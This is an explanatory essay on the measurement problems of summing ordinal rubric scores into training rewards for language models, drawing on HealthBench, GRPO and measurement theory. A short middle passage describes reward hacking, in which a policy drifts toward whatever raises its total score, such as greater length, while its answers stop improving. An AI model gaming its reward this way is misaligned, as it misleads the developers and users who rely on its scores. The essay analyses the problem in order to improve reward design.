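# Measurement problems in summing ordinal rubric scores into a single reward

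## How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a piece of work, usually with a weight on each criterion. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric-based training, traces them to educational assessment, where they were a remedy for marks based on a reader's overall impression. Developers of large language models have adopted rubrics, first to grade their models' answers and later to train models on those grades.

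Training requires a single number per answer, called the reward, but a rubric produces a score for each criterion. The usual aggregation rule multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. This may often be harmless, but many of the scores are ordinal ratings, which means that a 4 is better than a 3 and a 3 is better than a 2, but the two steps are not necessarily the same size. Psychometricians and decision analysts have argued for decades about when it is valid to add such numbers, and the question now has practical consequences because language models learn from the sum.

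### From prompt to reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version of the procedure that many later papers start from. One of its medical prompts is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (blood that is far too acidic) in the first four hours. Working from a reference answer, GPT-4o wrote a seven-criterion rubric for this prompt. The two Essential criteria require the answer to apply the right formula and to recommend about 150 mEq over the four hours. Three criteria are Important (for instance, explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first), one is Optional, and one is a Pitfall about the danger of overcorrection. For training, the researchers assigned each label a weight by hand: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall.

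The model in training, called the policy, then writes an answer. A second language model, the LLM judge, checks the answer against each criterion separately and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The reward is the normalized weighted sum:

R = Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here sⱼ is the verdict on criterion j and wⱼ is its weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps R between 0 and 1, so prompts with long and short rubrics give comparable rewards. The weights in the bicarbonate rubric add up to 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the recommended dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, even though the question asked for the dose.

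A rubric can score each criterion pass/fail, or it can rate a few broad dimensions of quality, such as accuracy or clarity, on a short scale like 1 to 5. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, call such rating scales the most common format for scoring a dimension, and describe the move to yes/no checks as a response to the scales' subjectivity. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write that binary checklists are easy to combine but coarse, and they place descriptions of several levels of performance between checklists and free-text criticism.

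Finer scores are possible too. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge award any part of a criterion's weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge model's log-probability of "Yes" minus its log-probability of "No" instead of a verdict. All of these numbers can go into the same formula, and the arithmetic works whatever they mean.

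Criteria that describe faults need separate treatment, and conventions differ. In their training runs, Gunjal and colleagues phrase these criteria positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so an answer gets the weight only if it avoids the fault. The other convention keeps a negative weight. An answer with the fault loses points in the numerator, while the denominator sums only the positive weights, as in the formula in *RAR^2* (2026), a paper about unreliable judges. A perfect answer still scores 1, but a bad one can score below 0, which some implementations then raise to 0. An empty answer may collect points for every fault it avoids under the first convention, but it gets none under the second.

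### Physicians' points in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses negative points heavily. Physicians wrote 48,562 pass/fail criteria for its 5,000 health conversations, with each criterion tied to one conversation and worth between −10 and +10 points. A criterion has positive points if it describes something a good answer does, and negative points if it describes an error or omission that could hurt someone.

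Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, work through a case while testing their company's medical assistant. A clinician writes that a hemophilia patient has a joint bleed that will not stop and that the patient's blood pressure is dropping. The example has four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 | No |
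| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes |
| Gives specific dosing for factor replacement | +8 | No |

The assistant collects 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, which is −0.12.

The −10 penalty can change which answer ranks higher. Suppose another answer covers the fluids and the exact dosing but never mentions calling for help. It scores (7 + 8 − 10)/25 = 0.20, below the 0.40 of an answer that calls for help at once and does nothing else. Without the penalty, it would score 0.60 and rank above the answer that calls for help, which would still score 0.40. The rubric in effect counts the same omission twice, as a lost +10 and as a −10, and the answer that calls for help ranks higher only because of this double counting.

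Published descriptions of HealthBench differ on how to handle a negative score such as −0.12. Ravichandran and colleagues clip each answer's score to the range from 0 to 1, as does *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for summarizing clinical evidence that borrows the HealthBench formula. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets a single conversation score below 0, then averages all conversations with equal weight. For HealthBench Professional, a sister benchmark, *InclusionMed* (2026) clips only the final average. Clipping each answer gives a dangerous answer and a blank one the same score of 0, while averaging first lets the dangerous answer lower the model's result.

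### How the reward changes the model

Most of the training experiments on rubrics use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers (16 in Gunjal and colleagues' work, 32 in Bhattarai and colleagues'), and the judge scores each one. To calculate an answer's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and, in the standard version, divides the difference by the group's standard deviation.

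With four answers at 0.81, 0.62, 0.62 and 0.43, the average is 0.62 and the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The training step then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the first answer and lowers it for every token in the last. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the intuition as comparing several answers to a single question. If all the answers in a group receive the same reward, the policy learns nothing from the comparison.

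Each update uses only the total score, so it carries no information about which criterion an answer failed. Over thousands of updates, the policy drifts toward whatever raises the total, whether or not the answers get better. Reward hacking occurs when the reward goes up while the answers move away from the quality it was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. Across the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. The theorem covers even policies that no training run would reach, so it does not predict that a given run will go wrong, but it does rule out a general guarantee that a non-trivial proxy is safe to optimize.

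### Comparing models and training them

People use rubric totals both to compare finished models and to train new ones, and a flawed total does different damage in each use. On a benchmark, the answers already exist, and readers can inspect the total, correct it or ignore it. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports that the medical model KMed-31B beat both GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 on raw totals on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. After its developers adjusted for answer length, KMed-31B scored 25.25 on a 100-point scale, below GPT-5.6-sol (41.21) and Claude Opus 5 (31.97). KMed-31B's answers averaged roughly 4,100 characters, and GPT-5.6-sol's about 1,700. Whichever ranking one prefers, the adjustment came after the models had answered and did not change them.

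In training, the total rubric score shapes the answers. If length were an easy way to earn points, the policy would become wordier well before anyone tabulated the scores. It is also easy to use the same kind of score for both training and evaluation. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric grading, supplied the rewards for a training run on 402 instruction-following prompts with about seven criteria each, and the average rubric score on the validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. Such a gain shows that training raised the score on prompts outside the training set, but another measure is needed to show that the answers improved in ways the rubric leaves out.

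### Why developers add the scores

Summing is the default in 2026, and Fan and colleagues call it that. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which criticizes the practice, reports that developers combine verdicts "most often by a weighted sum". *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), also critical, uses independent weighted scoring as the baseline for its own method. These are impressions from people in the field, not a count. The table of methods in Shan and Shao's survey is more mixed. Only two of its nineteen systems are labelled simply "weighted sum", and one of those also has a version in which the judge gives a single overall score. However, several of the others are variations on weighting, and the table includes methods that hardly resemble a checklist. According to *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, many systems that do sum scores use equal weights because nobody has the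 data to set better ones.

Rubrics are used mainly because some tasks have no automatic checker. A compiler or a test suite can check code, and a program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, but no such program exists for medical advice or a legal memo. A rubric breaks the judgment into criteria that a language model can check one at a time, and adding the scores is the simplest way to combine them into one number.

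Adding scores also gives partial credit. A pass/fail check of the whole answer has two possible outcomes, which is little use early in training, when nearly every answer fails. Seven pass/fail criteria allow up to 128 patterns of success and, with suitable weights, nearly as many distinct rewards, so the algorithm can distinguish a bad answer from a mediocre one. This is Bhattarai and colleagues' main argument for rubrics. They also argue that if the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the normalized total of M equally weighted criteria has 1/M of the error variance of a single criterion. They concede that errors shared across criteria do not cancel, as when a judge that is too generous toward confident prose on one criterion is likely to be too generous on the next.

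Rubric scores are also easier to interpret than scores from reward models trained on human preferences, which come without a breakdown by criterion. When an answer scores 0.81, a developer can look up which criteria it missed, and can raise a weight or add a criterion if the policy starts to neglect something. This advantage comes from the list of verdicts, since the total alone doesn't show which criteria the answer missed.

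### Two answers, one point apart

Suppose an LLM judge rates two answers to the same medical question from 1 to 5 on three dimensions, with equal weights.

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Answer B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

Answer A scores two points lower than B on accuracy, one point higher on completeness and two points higher on clarity, so its total is one point higher. On a benchmark, this counts in favour of the model that wrote A. If these two answers form a group in GRPO, the average is 11.5, so A gets a positive advantage and B a negative one, and training moves the policy toward thorough, well-written answers with poor accuracy. Dividing by the total weight or rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1 doesn't change the order.

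It is not obvious that A should win. The total treats every step on the scale as equal, but the step from 4 to 5 may not be as large as the step from 2 to 3. It also exchanges points of clarity for points of accuracy one for one, though the two may have no common unit that would justify this exchange rate, or any other. A developer who cares more about accuracy could double its weight, but would then have to say what unit is being doubled. Even with equal steps, a common unit and sensible weights, it is unclear whether good writing should be able to make up for wrong medical advice.

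## What adding ordinal ratings assumes

Answer A beats answer B by 12 to 11 only if a rating of 5 is worth five points, a rating of 4 is worth four, and so on. These values are labels, not measurements, and the person who wrote the scale could have chosen others. Whether A would keep its lead under other labels depends on the kind of scale the judge is using.

### Four kinds of scale

The usual vocabulary for measurement scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether it is possible to measure human sensations such as loudness. After seven years, its members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" meant. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) proposed counting any assignment of numbers by a rule as measurement, and classifying scales by which changes to the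 numbers preserve the information they record.

| Scale | Allowed change of numbers | Example | What survives the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one replacement | Numbers on football shirts | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Any replacement that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Also: greater or less |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Temperature in Celsius | Also: equality of differences |
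| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | Length | Also: ratios |

Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. If May was warmer on average than April in Celsius, it was also warmer in Fahrenheit, so comparing averages makes sense on an interval scale. Calling 20°C twice as warm as 10°C makes no sense, because the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F.

Stevens's rule was to use only statistics whose results hold under every transformation the scale allows. In *A reanalysis of Lord’s statistical treatment of football numbers*, Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) put the rule in terms of truth, so that a statement based on the numbers should stay true, or stay false, under all of those transformations. Measurement theorists call such a statement "meaningful" in a technical sense, which allows it to be false or useless. A meaningless statement can be easy to understand, but its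 truth depends on which of the allowed sets of numbers someone chose.

Stevens required an interval scale to have a procedure that shows when two differences are equal. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (Williams, 2021) gives the example of a mercury thermometer. Provided that mercury expands evenly, one can hold a ruler against the tube and compare the rise from freezer to fridge with the rise from fridge to living room. An LLM judge that rates accuracy from 1 to 5 puts the answer into one of five ordered categories without comparing the distance between categories 2 and 3 with the distance between 4 and 5.

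### The argument against the sum

The case against adding such ratings has four premises:

1. The ratings on a dimension carry order and nothing more.
2. Any other numbers in the same order therefore record the judge's verdicts equally well.
3. A conclusion about which answer is better should not depend on which of these numberings someone happened to choose.
4. The order of two sums can depend on exactly that.

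If all four hold, a higher total does not by itself show that an answer is better.

Evidence that the steps between a judge's ratings are equal could overturn the claim that the ratings carry only order. The numbers 1 to 5 would then be a better choice than other numbers in the same order. Agreement between judges and people about order does not show that the steps are equal. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, describe a judge that ranks five case summaries exactly as a human rater does, although the human finds three of them usable and the judge finds none. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that LLM raters can also agree closely on a scale whose steps are out of order.

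If the rating levels have only an order, any numbers that preserve that order can represent them. Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that the levels 1 to 5 could just as well be 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, or the letters A to E. This applies to numbers that a program substitutes after the judge has answered. Printing different numbers in the judge's instructions, however, can change the verdicts. When experiments in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels but kept their definitions, every judge was affected to some degree.

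The third premise is a norm, and a developer can reject it. According to Williams, one of the main objections to Stevens is that a researcher who codes the levels 1 to 4 may not care what would have happened under another coding. A developer could similarly say that the reward is whatever the formula produces. That position is coherent, but "A scored higher" then means only that the formula gave A a larger number, and the developer needs some other reason to believe that A is the better medical answer.

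A more promising reply is to defend the spacing as a deliberate choice. The scoring formula in *CalibratedRubric* (2026), a method for building and filtering rubrics, allows this because it includes a function for each criterion that maps the possible responses to values between 0 and 1. Someone who writes down 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for a five-point scale makes the choice of equal spacing visible and has to justify it, whereas using the labels 1 to 5 as scores assumes the same spacing by default.

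### Recoding the two answers

We can prove the fourth premise arithmetically by replacing the ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the running example with 0, 1, 5, 8 and 9.

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 → 1 | 5 → 9 | 5 → 9 | 12 → 19 |
| Answer B | 4 → 8 | 4 → 8 | 3 → 5 | 11 → 21 |

The ratings are still in the same order, but B now leads by two points. The new numbers are also plausible, since they fit the view that the big improvements happen in the middle of the scale, where an answer goes from mostly bad to mostly good, and that polishing an already good answer adds little.

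It is possible to work out exactly what the order depends on. Think of each rating as a climb from 1, one step at a time. All three of A's ratings reach 2, and so do all three of B's. Two of A's ratings reach 3, against three of B's. Two ratings of each answer reach 4. Two of A's reach 5, and none of B's do. Most of the steps cancel, which leaves

A − B = 2 × (step from 4 to 5) − (step from 2 to 3)

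With equal steps, A's lead is 2 − 1 = 1, as in the original scoring. In the recoded version, it is 2 − 4 = −2. So A should win if the step from 2 to 3 is less than twice the step from 4 to 5, and B should win if it is more than twice. We can't tell which is true from the six ratings.

Doubling the weight on accuracy puts B ahead by 15 to 14. Relabelling the top category as 6 then puts A back in front by 16 to 15, so the order still depends on the numbers assigned to the categories.

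### When every recoding gives the same order

Some pairs of answers keep their order under any recoding. Which pairs do depends on whether each dimension can have its own recoding or all dimensions must share one.

Separate recodings are appropriate if a 4 for accuracy and a 4 for clarity share only the numeral, as is the case in many rubrics. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) examined a 100-point Korean writing rubric whose 16 criteria have different printed scales. The criterion for suitable register allows only 0 or 5, and its points count toward the same total as points from finer scales.

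When each dimension can be recoded separately, the order of two totals is guaranteed to hold only if one answer is at least as good as the other on every dimension. If A is at least as good as B everywhere, every recoding preserves that, so A's total stays at or above B's. If each answer leads on some dimension, shrinking the steps where A leads to almost nothing and stretching the steps where B leads gives B the higher total. Doing the opposite gives A the higher total. This holds for any positive weights.

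Few comparisons may meet this condition. If two answers had random ratings on a five-point scale, there would be about a 42% chance that one was at least as good as the other on all of three dimensions, and under a 6% chance with seven dimensions. Real ratings tend to rise and fall together, so pairs that meet the condition are more common than this. But GRPO compares answers that one policy wrote to one prompt, and these may often be so close in quality that their order depends on trade-offs between dimensions.

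A shared recoding makes the stronger assumption that a 4 means the same level of quality on every dimension, even if nobody knows how much that level is worth. In return, more pairs of answers can be ranked without knowing the right recoding. With equal weights, we can check a pair by sorting each answer's ratings from highest to lowest and comparing the two lists position by position. The order of the totals holds under every shared, order-preserving recoding only when one list is at least as high as the other in every position.

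If one answer is rated 2, 5, 4 and another 4, 3, 2, each is higher on at least one criterion, so recoding each criterion separately could reverse the order of their totals. When sorted, the ratings are 5, 4, 2 and 4, 3, 2. The first answer's ratings are at least as high in every position, so its total is higher under any shared recoding. Answers A and B fail this test because 5, 5, 2 is higher than 4, 4, 3 in the first two positions but lower in the last.

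Comparing sorted ratings works because each rating can be treated as a series of steps up the scale. If one answer's sorted ratings are at least as high as another's in every position, then at least as many of its ratings reach each level. Subtracting the other answer's total from its total therefore leaves only steps that are added, so the difference can't be negative. If fewer of its ratings reach even one level, a large enough step up to that level will give it the lower total.

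Statisticians call the same condition stochastic dominance. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, apply it to groups of people. In one of their invented surveys, 100 first-year Marines and 100 college students say how often they feel sad:

| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines | 40 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
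| Students | 5 | 12 | 19 | 44 | 20 |

On a scale from 1 to 5, the students average 3.62 and the Marines 2.75, so the students look sadder. But more Marines than students are always sad, and coding "always" as 14 instead of 5 gives the Marines the higher mean, 5.45 to 5.42. Schnuerch and colleagues recommend checking for dominance before comparing means. Dominance guarantees the order of the means, but the converse does not hold.

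Replacing the sum with a statistic that survives recoding, such as the median or minimum, removes the dependence on arbitrary numbers, but someone still has to decide which feature of the ratings matters. Under any shared recoding, A has the higher median rating (5 against 4) and B has the higher minimum (3 against 2). Both comparisons are meaningful in the technical sense, but they rank the two answers in opposite orders.

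### Football numbers

In *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, Lord (1953) told the best-known story against Stevens's rule. A retired professor of psychometrics sells shirt numbers to college football teams from a vending machine. The freshmen complain that their 1,600 numbers are too low, and the professor suspects that someone has tampered with the machine. Shirt numbers only identify players, so Stevens's rule forbids averaging them.

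A statistician averages the freshmen's numbers anyway and gets 50.3. The machine's original stock has a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0. Whatever the distribution, a random sample of 1,600 from that stock would have a mean that far from 54.3 less than 1% of the time. The professor protests that one can't do arithmetic with football numbers, and the statistician answers, "The numbers don't know that." The professor then draws more than a billion samples, and only two have a mean as far from 54.3 as the freshmen's.

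The statistician is right about the machine. Zand Scholten and Borsboom reply that this is because the conclusion concerns the machine, not the players' identities. A machine's bias toward low numbers forms an interval scale, because drawing equally from two machines gives a mixture with a bias halfway between theirs, and the mean tracks that bias. The story would contradict Stevens only if the average had revealed something about the players. In a later work quoted in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, Stevens asked whether people who average players' numbers are trying to say something about the players. Lord conceded in 1954 that conclusions about an ordinal property require methods that use only order, if they are to hold regardless of the scale.

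Developers can use rubric totals to answer questions about the judge's output or about the answers it scored. They can compare averages to check whether the judge has started giving higher totals since last week, because that question is about the judge's output. Ranking A above B is a claim about the answers, and Lord's story doesn't support it.

### Do statistical methods depend on the type of scale?

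Some statisticians concluded more broadly that the type of scale has no bearing on which statistics are valid. A statistical test is used to check whether a set of numbers could be a random sample from some larger population, and what the numbers measure doesn't affect that. Williams agrees in part, since the assumptions behind a t-test, the standard test for a difference between two means, concern the distribution of the data, not Stevens's scale types.

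In Williams's example, four people rate their satisfaction with life on a four-level scale, and the two who own pets give the two highest ratings. If the levels are coded as 1, 2, 3 and 4, a t-test gives a p-value of 0.106, which is too high to count as evidence of a difference. If they are coded as 0, 1, 1000 and 1002, the p-value falls below 0.001. A test that uses only ranks gives a p-value of 0.33 with either coding. Even if each t-test were a sound analysis of its own numbers, a researcher who wants to know whether pet owners are more satisfied would have two conflicting results and no reason to prefer either.

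Defenders of common practice usually argue instead that standard statistical tests are robust. Norman (2010), in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics*, answers journal reviewers who reject these tests because a sample is small, the data are not normally distributed, or the data come from Likert scales, on which people mark how far they agree with a statement. Norman replies that research going back to the 1930s shows that the tests give nearly correct results anyway. Stevens had similarly conceded that averaging ordinal data often "leads to fruitful results", and he thought the averages were wrong only to the extent that the steps are unequal.

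This is a good defence of many survey analyses, because moderately uneven steps will seldom reverse a big difference between two large groups. It is weaker for rubric totals. GRPO compares A with B using only three ratings for each answer, rather than averages over many respondents, so a one-point lead can easily depend on the spacing. Errors in spacing also don't cancel out over many prompts, as random errors would, because a scale that overvalues the step from 4 to 5 does so on every prompt. GRPO also uses the size of the gaps between totals, so recoding can change an update even when it doesn't change the order of the answers.

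Another defence holds that single ratings are ordinal but the sum of many ratings is an interval scale. Williams answers that adding ratings may make their distribution look more like a bell curve but provides no way to tell whether two differences are equal. The dispute is nearly a century old and still open. According to Syiem and Velloso, researchers largely agree that one should not treat a single item as an interval scale, but disagree about sums of several related items.

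Researchers are divided in practice too. Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers from a leading human-computer interaction conference in 2024. Of the 257 tests that compared several groups or factors on ordinal data, 71 were ordinary analyses of variance, which rely on means, and 126 were rank-based Kruskal-Wallis or Friedman tests.

Adding ratings is harder to defend for rubrics than for questionnaires. People who defend adding questionnaire answers rely on there being several questions about one attitude. A rubric has only one rating for each quality, and qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clarity are different from one another.

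### False alarms, misses and reversals

Liddell and Kruschke (2018) provide the strongest evidence against the robustness defence in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*. They surveyed three leading psychology journals for articles that mentioned "Likert" and found that every article that analysed ordinal data treated the ratings as interval data. They also showed that this can produce false differences, hide real ones, and reverse the order of two groups.

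*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* treats ratings as reflecting an underlying quality that varies continuously. Cut-offs divide that quality into rating categories. The lowest and highest categories include everything beyond the last cut-off at each end, so the average rating depends on how spread out the quality is as well as on its true average. A graph in the paper illustrates this.

Suppose the quality of two models' answers follows bell curves, the first with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A judge rates both from 1 to 5, with cut-offs at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The first model's ratings average about 4.48 and the second's about 4.23. The model with the higher mean quality gets the lower average rating because its best answers can't score above 5, while its bad answers still pull the average down.

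The cut-offs in this example are evenly spaced, so even spacing alone does not make it safe to average ratings on a benchmark. More data doesn't help, because the average settles on the wrong value. Liddell and Kruschke also found that averaging several ordinal items does not reduce the problem. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) apply the criticism to AI leaderboards, which they say routinely treat judges' ordinal scores as interval data.

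Liddell and Kruschke show that these errors can happen, but not that they are common. My example needed one model to be four times as variable as the other. Their remedy, the ordered-probit model, estimates the cut-offs and the underlying averages together, but it makes its own assumptions, including that the ratings reflect a continuous quality with a bell-shaped distribution.

### Is there a quantity to measure?

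The psychologist Joel Michell questions whether such an underlying quantity exists. He defends what Williams calls the classical theory of measurement, on which measuring something means estimating how many times greater it is than a unit. A height of 185 centimetres, for example, is 185 times one centimetre. Only some attributes have the structure that makes such ratios possible, and the mathematician Otto Hölder worked out the necessary conditions in 1901. Being able to order things is not enough, so on this view an ordinal scale is not measurement. Michell objects that researchers in psychology observe order and then claim that their scales have equal intervals, without evidence that the attribute has the structure this requires.

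Williams illustrates the worry with intelligence tests. Someone with an IQ of 120 may know facts that someone with an IQ of 100 doesn't, or may know the trick of remembering digits in groups. These particular pieces of knowledge and skill need not add up to a larger amount of one uniform thing. The accuracy of medical answers could be similar. An answer rated 2 might use the right formula but get the dose wrong, while an answer rated 4 gets the dose right but leaves out a warning. These are different faults, and there may be no single quantity that the second answer has more of.

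If Michell is right about accuracy, the steps on the scale have no sizes to discover, so looking for the correct recoding is a mistake. A developer could still decide how much to reward each level, but would then be choosing numbers based on a preference between kinds of answer, and would have to defend them as preferences. Zand Scholten and Borsboom are more practical. They think psychological research would stop if researchers had to prove the type of every scale first, so they ask researchers to commit to a scale type, give plausible reasons for it, and check that their conclusions do not depend on the particular numbers.

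### What pass/fail criteria solve

Pass/fail criteria avoid the problem of unequal steps, because a scale with two points has only one step. Suppose a recoding replaces fail (0) with p and pass (1) with q, where q is greater than p. A verdict s then becomes p + (q − p)s, which is a linear function of s with positive slope, so an interval scale would allow any such recoding.

The recoding still changes the size of the step. In the weighted sum, criterion j contributes wⱼsⱼ. After recoding it contributes

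wⱼpⱼ + wⱼ(qⱼ − pⱼ)sⱼ

The first part is the same for every answer, so it cannot affect their order. The second part is the old criterion with a new weight, wⱼ(qⱼ − pⱼ). For example, coding a pass as 2 instead of 1 is the same as doubling the weight.

In the bicarbonate rubric, the answer that fails only the dose criterion scores 0.81. An answer that gets the dose right but fails two Important criteria scores 3.9/5.3, or 0.74. If a pass on the dose counts as 2, the scores become 4.3/6.3 (0.68) and 4.9/6.3 (0.78), and the order reverses. This reversal cannot happen when all criteria share one coding, and the order is then as reliable as the weights. If the weights are arbitrary, the order is guaranteed only when one answer passes every criterion that the other passes.

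Pass/fail scoring can also hide a choice about how much each step on the scale is worth, because the pass mark gives all the value to one step and none to the others. Suppose a developer converts the ratings of A and B into passes and fails. If only a 5 counts as a pass, A wins by two passes to none. With a pass mark of 4, they tie at two each, and with a pass mark of 3, B wins by three to two.

A developer can keep the finer distinctions by writing several pass/fail criteria for one dimension, such as "gets the main facts right" and "contains no errors", but this recreates a rating scale whose step sizes are the weights. The number of passes is exact, but one more pass can mean a corrected dose or a tidier opening sentence, and only the weights distinguish the two. Syiem and Velloso make the same point about test scores, where one more correct answer represents the same gain in understanding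 everywhere on the scale only if all the questions are equally difficult.

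## Whether LLM judges' ratings have equal steps

Whether answer A should rank above answer B depends on how the step from 2 to 3 compares with the step from 4 to 5. Thousands of ratings from several judges can provide evidence about the relative sizes of these steps, but only with a model of how a judge converts its assessment of an answer into a number.

### From an impression to a rating

As in Liddell and Kruschke's model, cut points divide a continuous variable into ratings. Here the variable is the judge's impression of quality. Suppose it runs from 0 to 100 on every dimension, with cut points at 20, 40, 60 and 80, so that each rating covers a 20-point band. If each rating stands for the middle of its band, all the steps are equal and A wins.

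With cut points at 20, 60, 80 and 90, the midpoints of the bands for ratings 2 to 5 are 40, 70, 85 and 95. The step from 2 to 3 is now 30 and the step from 4 to 5 is 10, so B scores higher, 240 to 230. A generous judge with cut points at 5, 15, 30 and 60 has wide bands at the top, so A scores higher, 170 to 112.5.

In most statistical versions, the impression has no upper limit, so the top band has no midpoint and the value of a 5 depends on which answers receive it. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the cut points are at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. If average quality is 0, answers rated 5 are on average 1.02 better than answers rated 4. If training raises average quality to 1.5 and the cut points stay the same, the difference grows to 1.26.

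### The many-facet Rasch model

Psychometricians often estimate such steps with the many-facet Rasch model, which also estimates how good each answer is and how strict each judge is. In the form that *Rating the Raters* uses, the formula is

log [P(rating k) / P(rating k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side is the log odds that a judge gives rating k rather than the rating just below it. On the right, θ is the answer's quality, δ is the item's difficulty (how hard it is for any answer to score well on that dimension), α is the judge's severity, and τₖ is the threshold for the step up to rating k. All of these are in logits, and adding one logit to the right side multiplies the odds by about 2.7. When the right side is 0, the two ratings are equally likely.

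Suppose δ and α are 0 and the thresholds for ratings 2, 3, 4 and 5 are −2, −1, 1 and 2. A 3 is then the most likely rating for any quality between −1 and 1. That range is two logits wide, while the ranges for 2 and 4 are each one logit wide. A one-logit improvement may or may not raise the most likely rating, depending on the answer's initial quality. Katoch and colleagues, who recommend this model for leaderboards, do not assume that the thresholds are equally spaced.

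Thresholds can also come out in the wrong order. If the thresholds for 3 and 4 are swapped, a 3 is more likely than a 2 only when quality is above 1, and more likely than a 4 only when quality is below −1, so 3 is never the most likely rating. At a quality of 0, a 2 and a 4 are each 2.7 times as likely as a 3. Better answers still get higher ratings on average, but the judges mostly skip the middle category, so the scale has fewer levels in practice than the rubric lists.

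### Disordered steps in ratings of hate speech

*Rating the Raters* fitted the model to ratings from nine LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The LLMs rated 5,990 social media comments on ten survey items, nine of which had five levels. The thresholds were in order for four items, including sentiment and respectfulness. The items on insults and the target group's status each had one step out of order. The thresholds for the items on dehumanization, violence and genocide followed no overall order.

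The LLMs nevertheless agreed well on the violence item, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Someone who checked only agreement would have concluded that the scale worked.

The problem may come more from the questions than from the LLMs. Human raters had similar trouble, and all three items were cut to two levels for them as well. "Agree" and "strongly agree" may differ little when the statement is that a comment calls for mass killing. A five-level scale for the clarity of a medical answer could work as well as the one for sentiment did, but a developer would have to check.

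Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted a version with one set of thresholds for all dimensions, which in effect assumes that the dimensions share a recoding. Their 17 small open-weight judges rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. The researchers called a summary hard to judge on a dimension if its ratings differed from the model's predictions by more than the median amount. For the LLMs, 74.7% of summaries were hard to judge on factual consistency and 34.8% on coherence. For human raters, the figures were 50.8% and 57.3%. The shared thresholds therefore fit LLM judges worst on factual consistency, the dimension closest to accuracy, either because the judges disagree about facts or because that dimension needs its own thresholds.

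### Strict and lenient judges

LLM judges can differ widely in severity even when their scores correlate about equally well with human scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 LLMs scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 points below, but all 12 had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. On four sets of English essays, each marked by two trained people, the LLMs' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's. Severity also changes between model versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

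A judge's severity doesn't cancel out within a GRPO group, even though one judge usually scores every answer, because the scale has cut points. A lenient judge may give two good answers a 5 each where a strict judge gives them a 3 and a 4, so severity affects which differences between answers show up in the total score. Severity can also vary by dimension. In *Rating the Raters*, it differed significantly from the LLM's general level in 30 of the 90 combinations of LLM and survey item.

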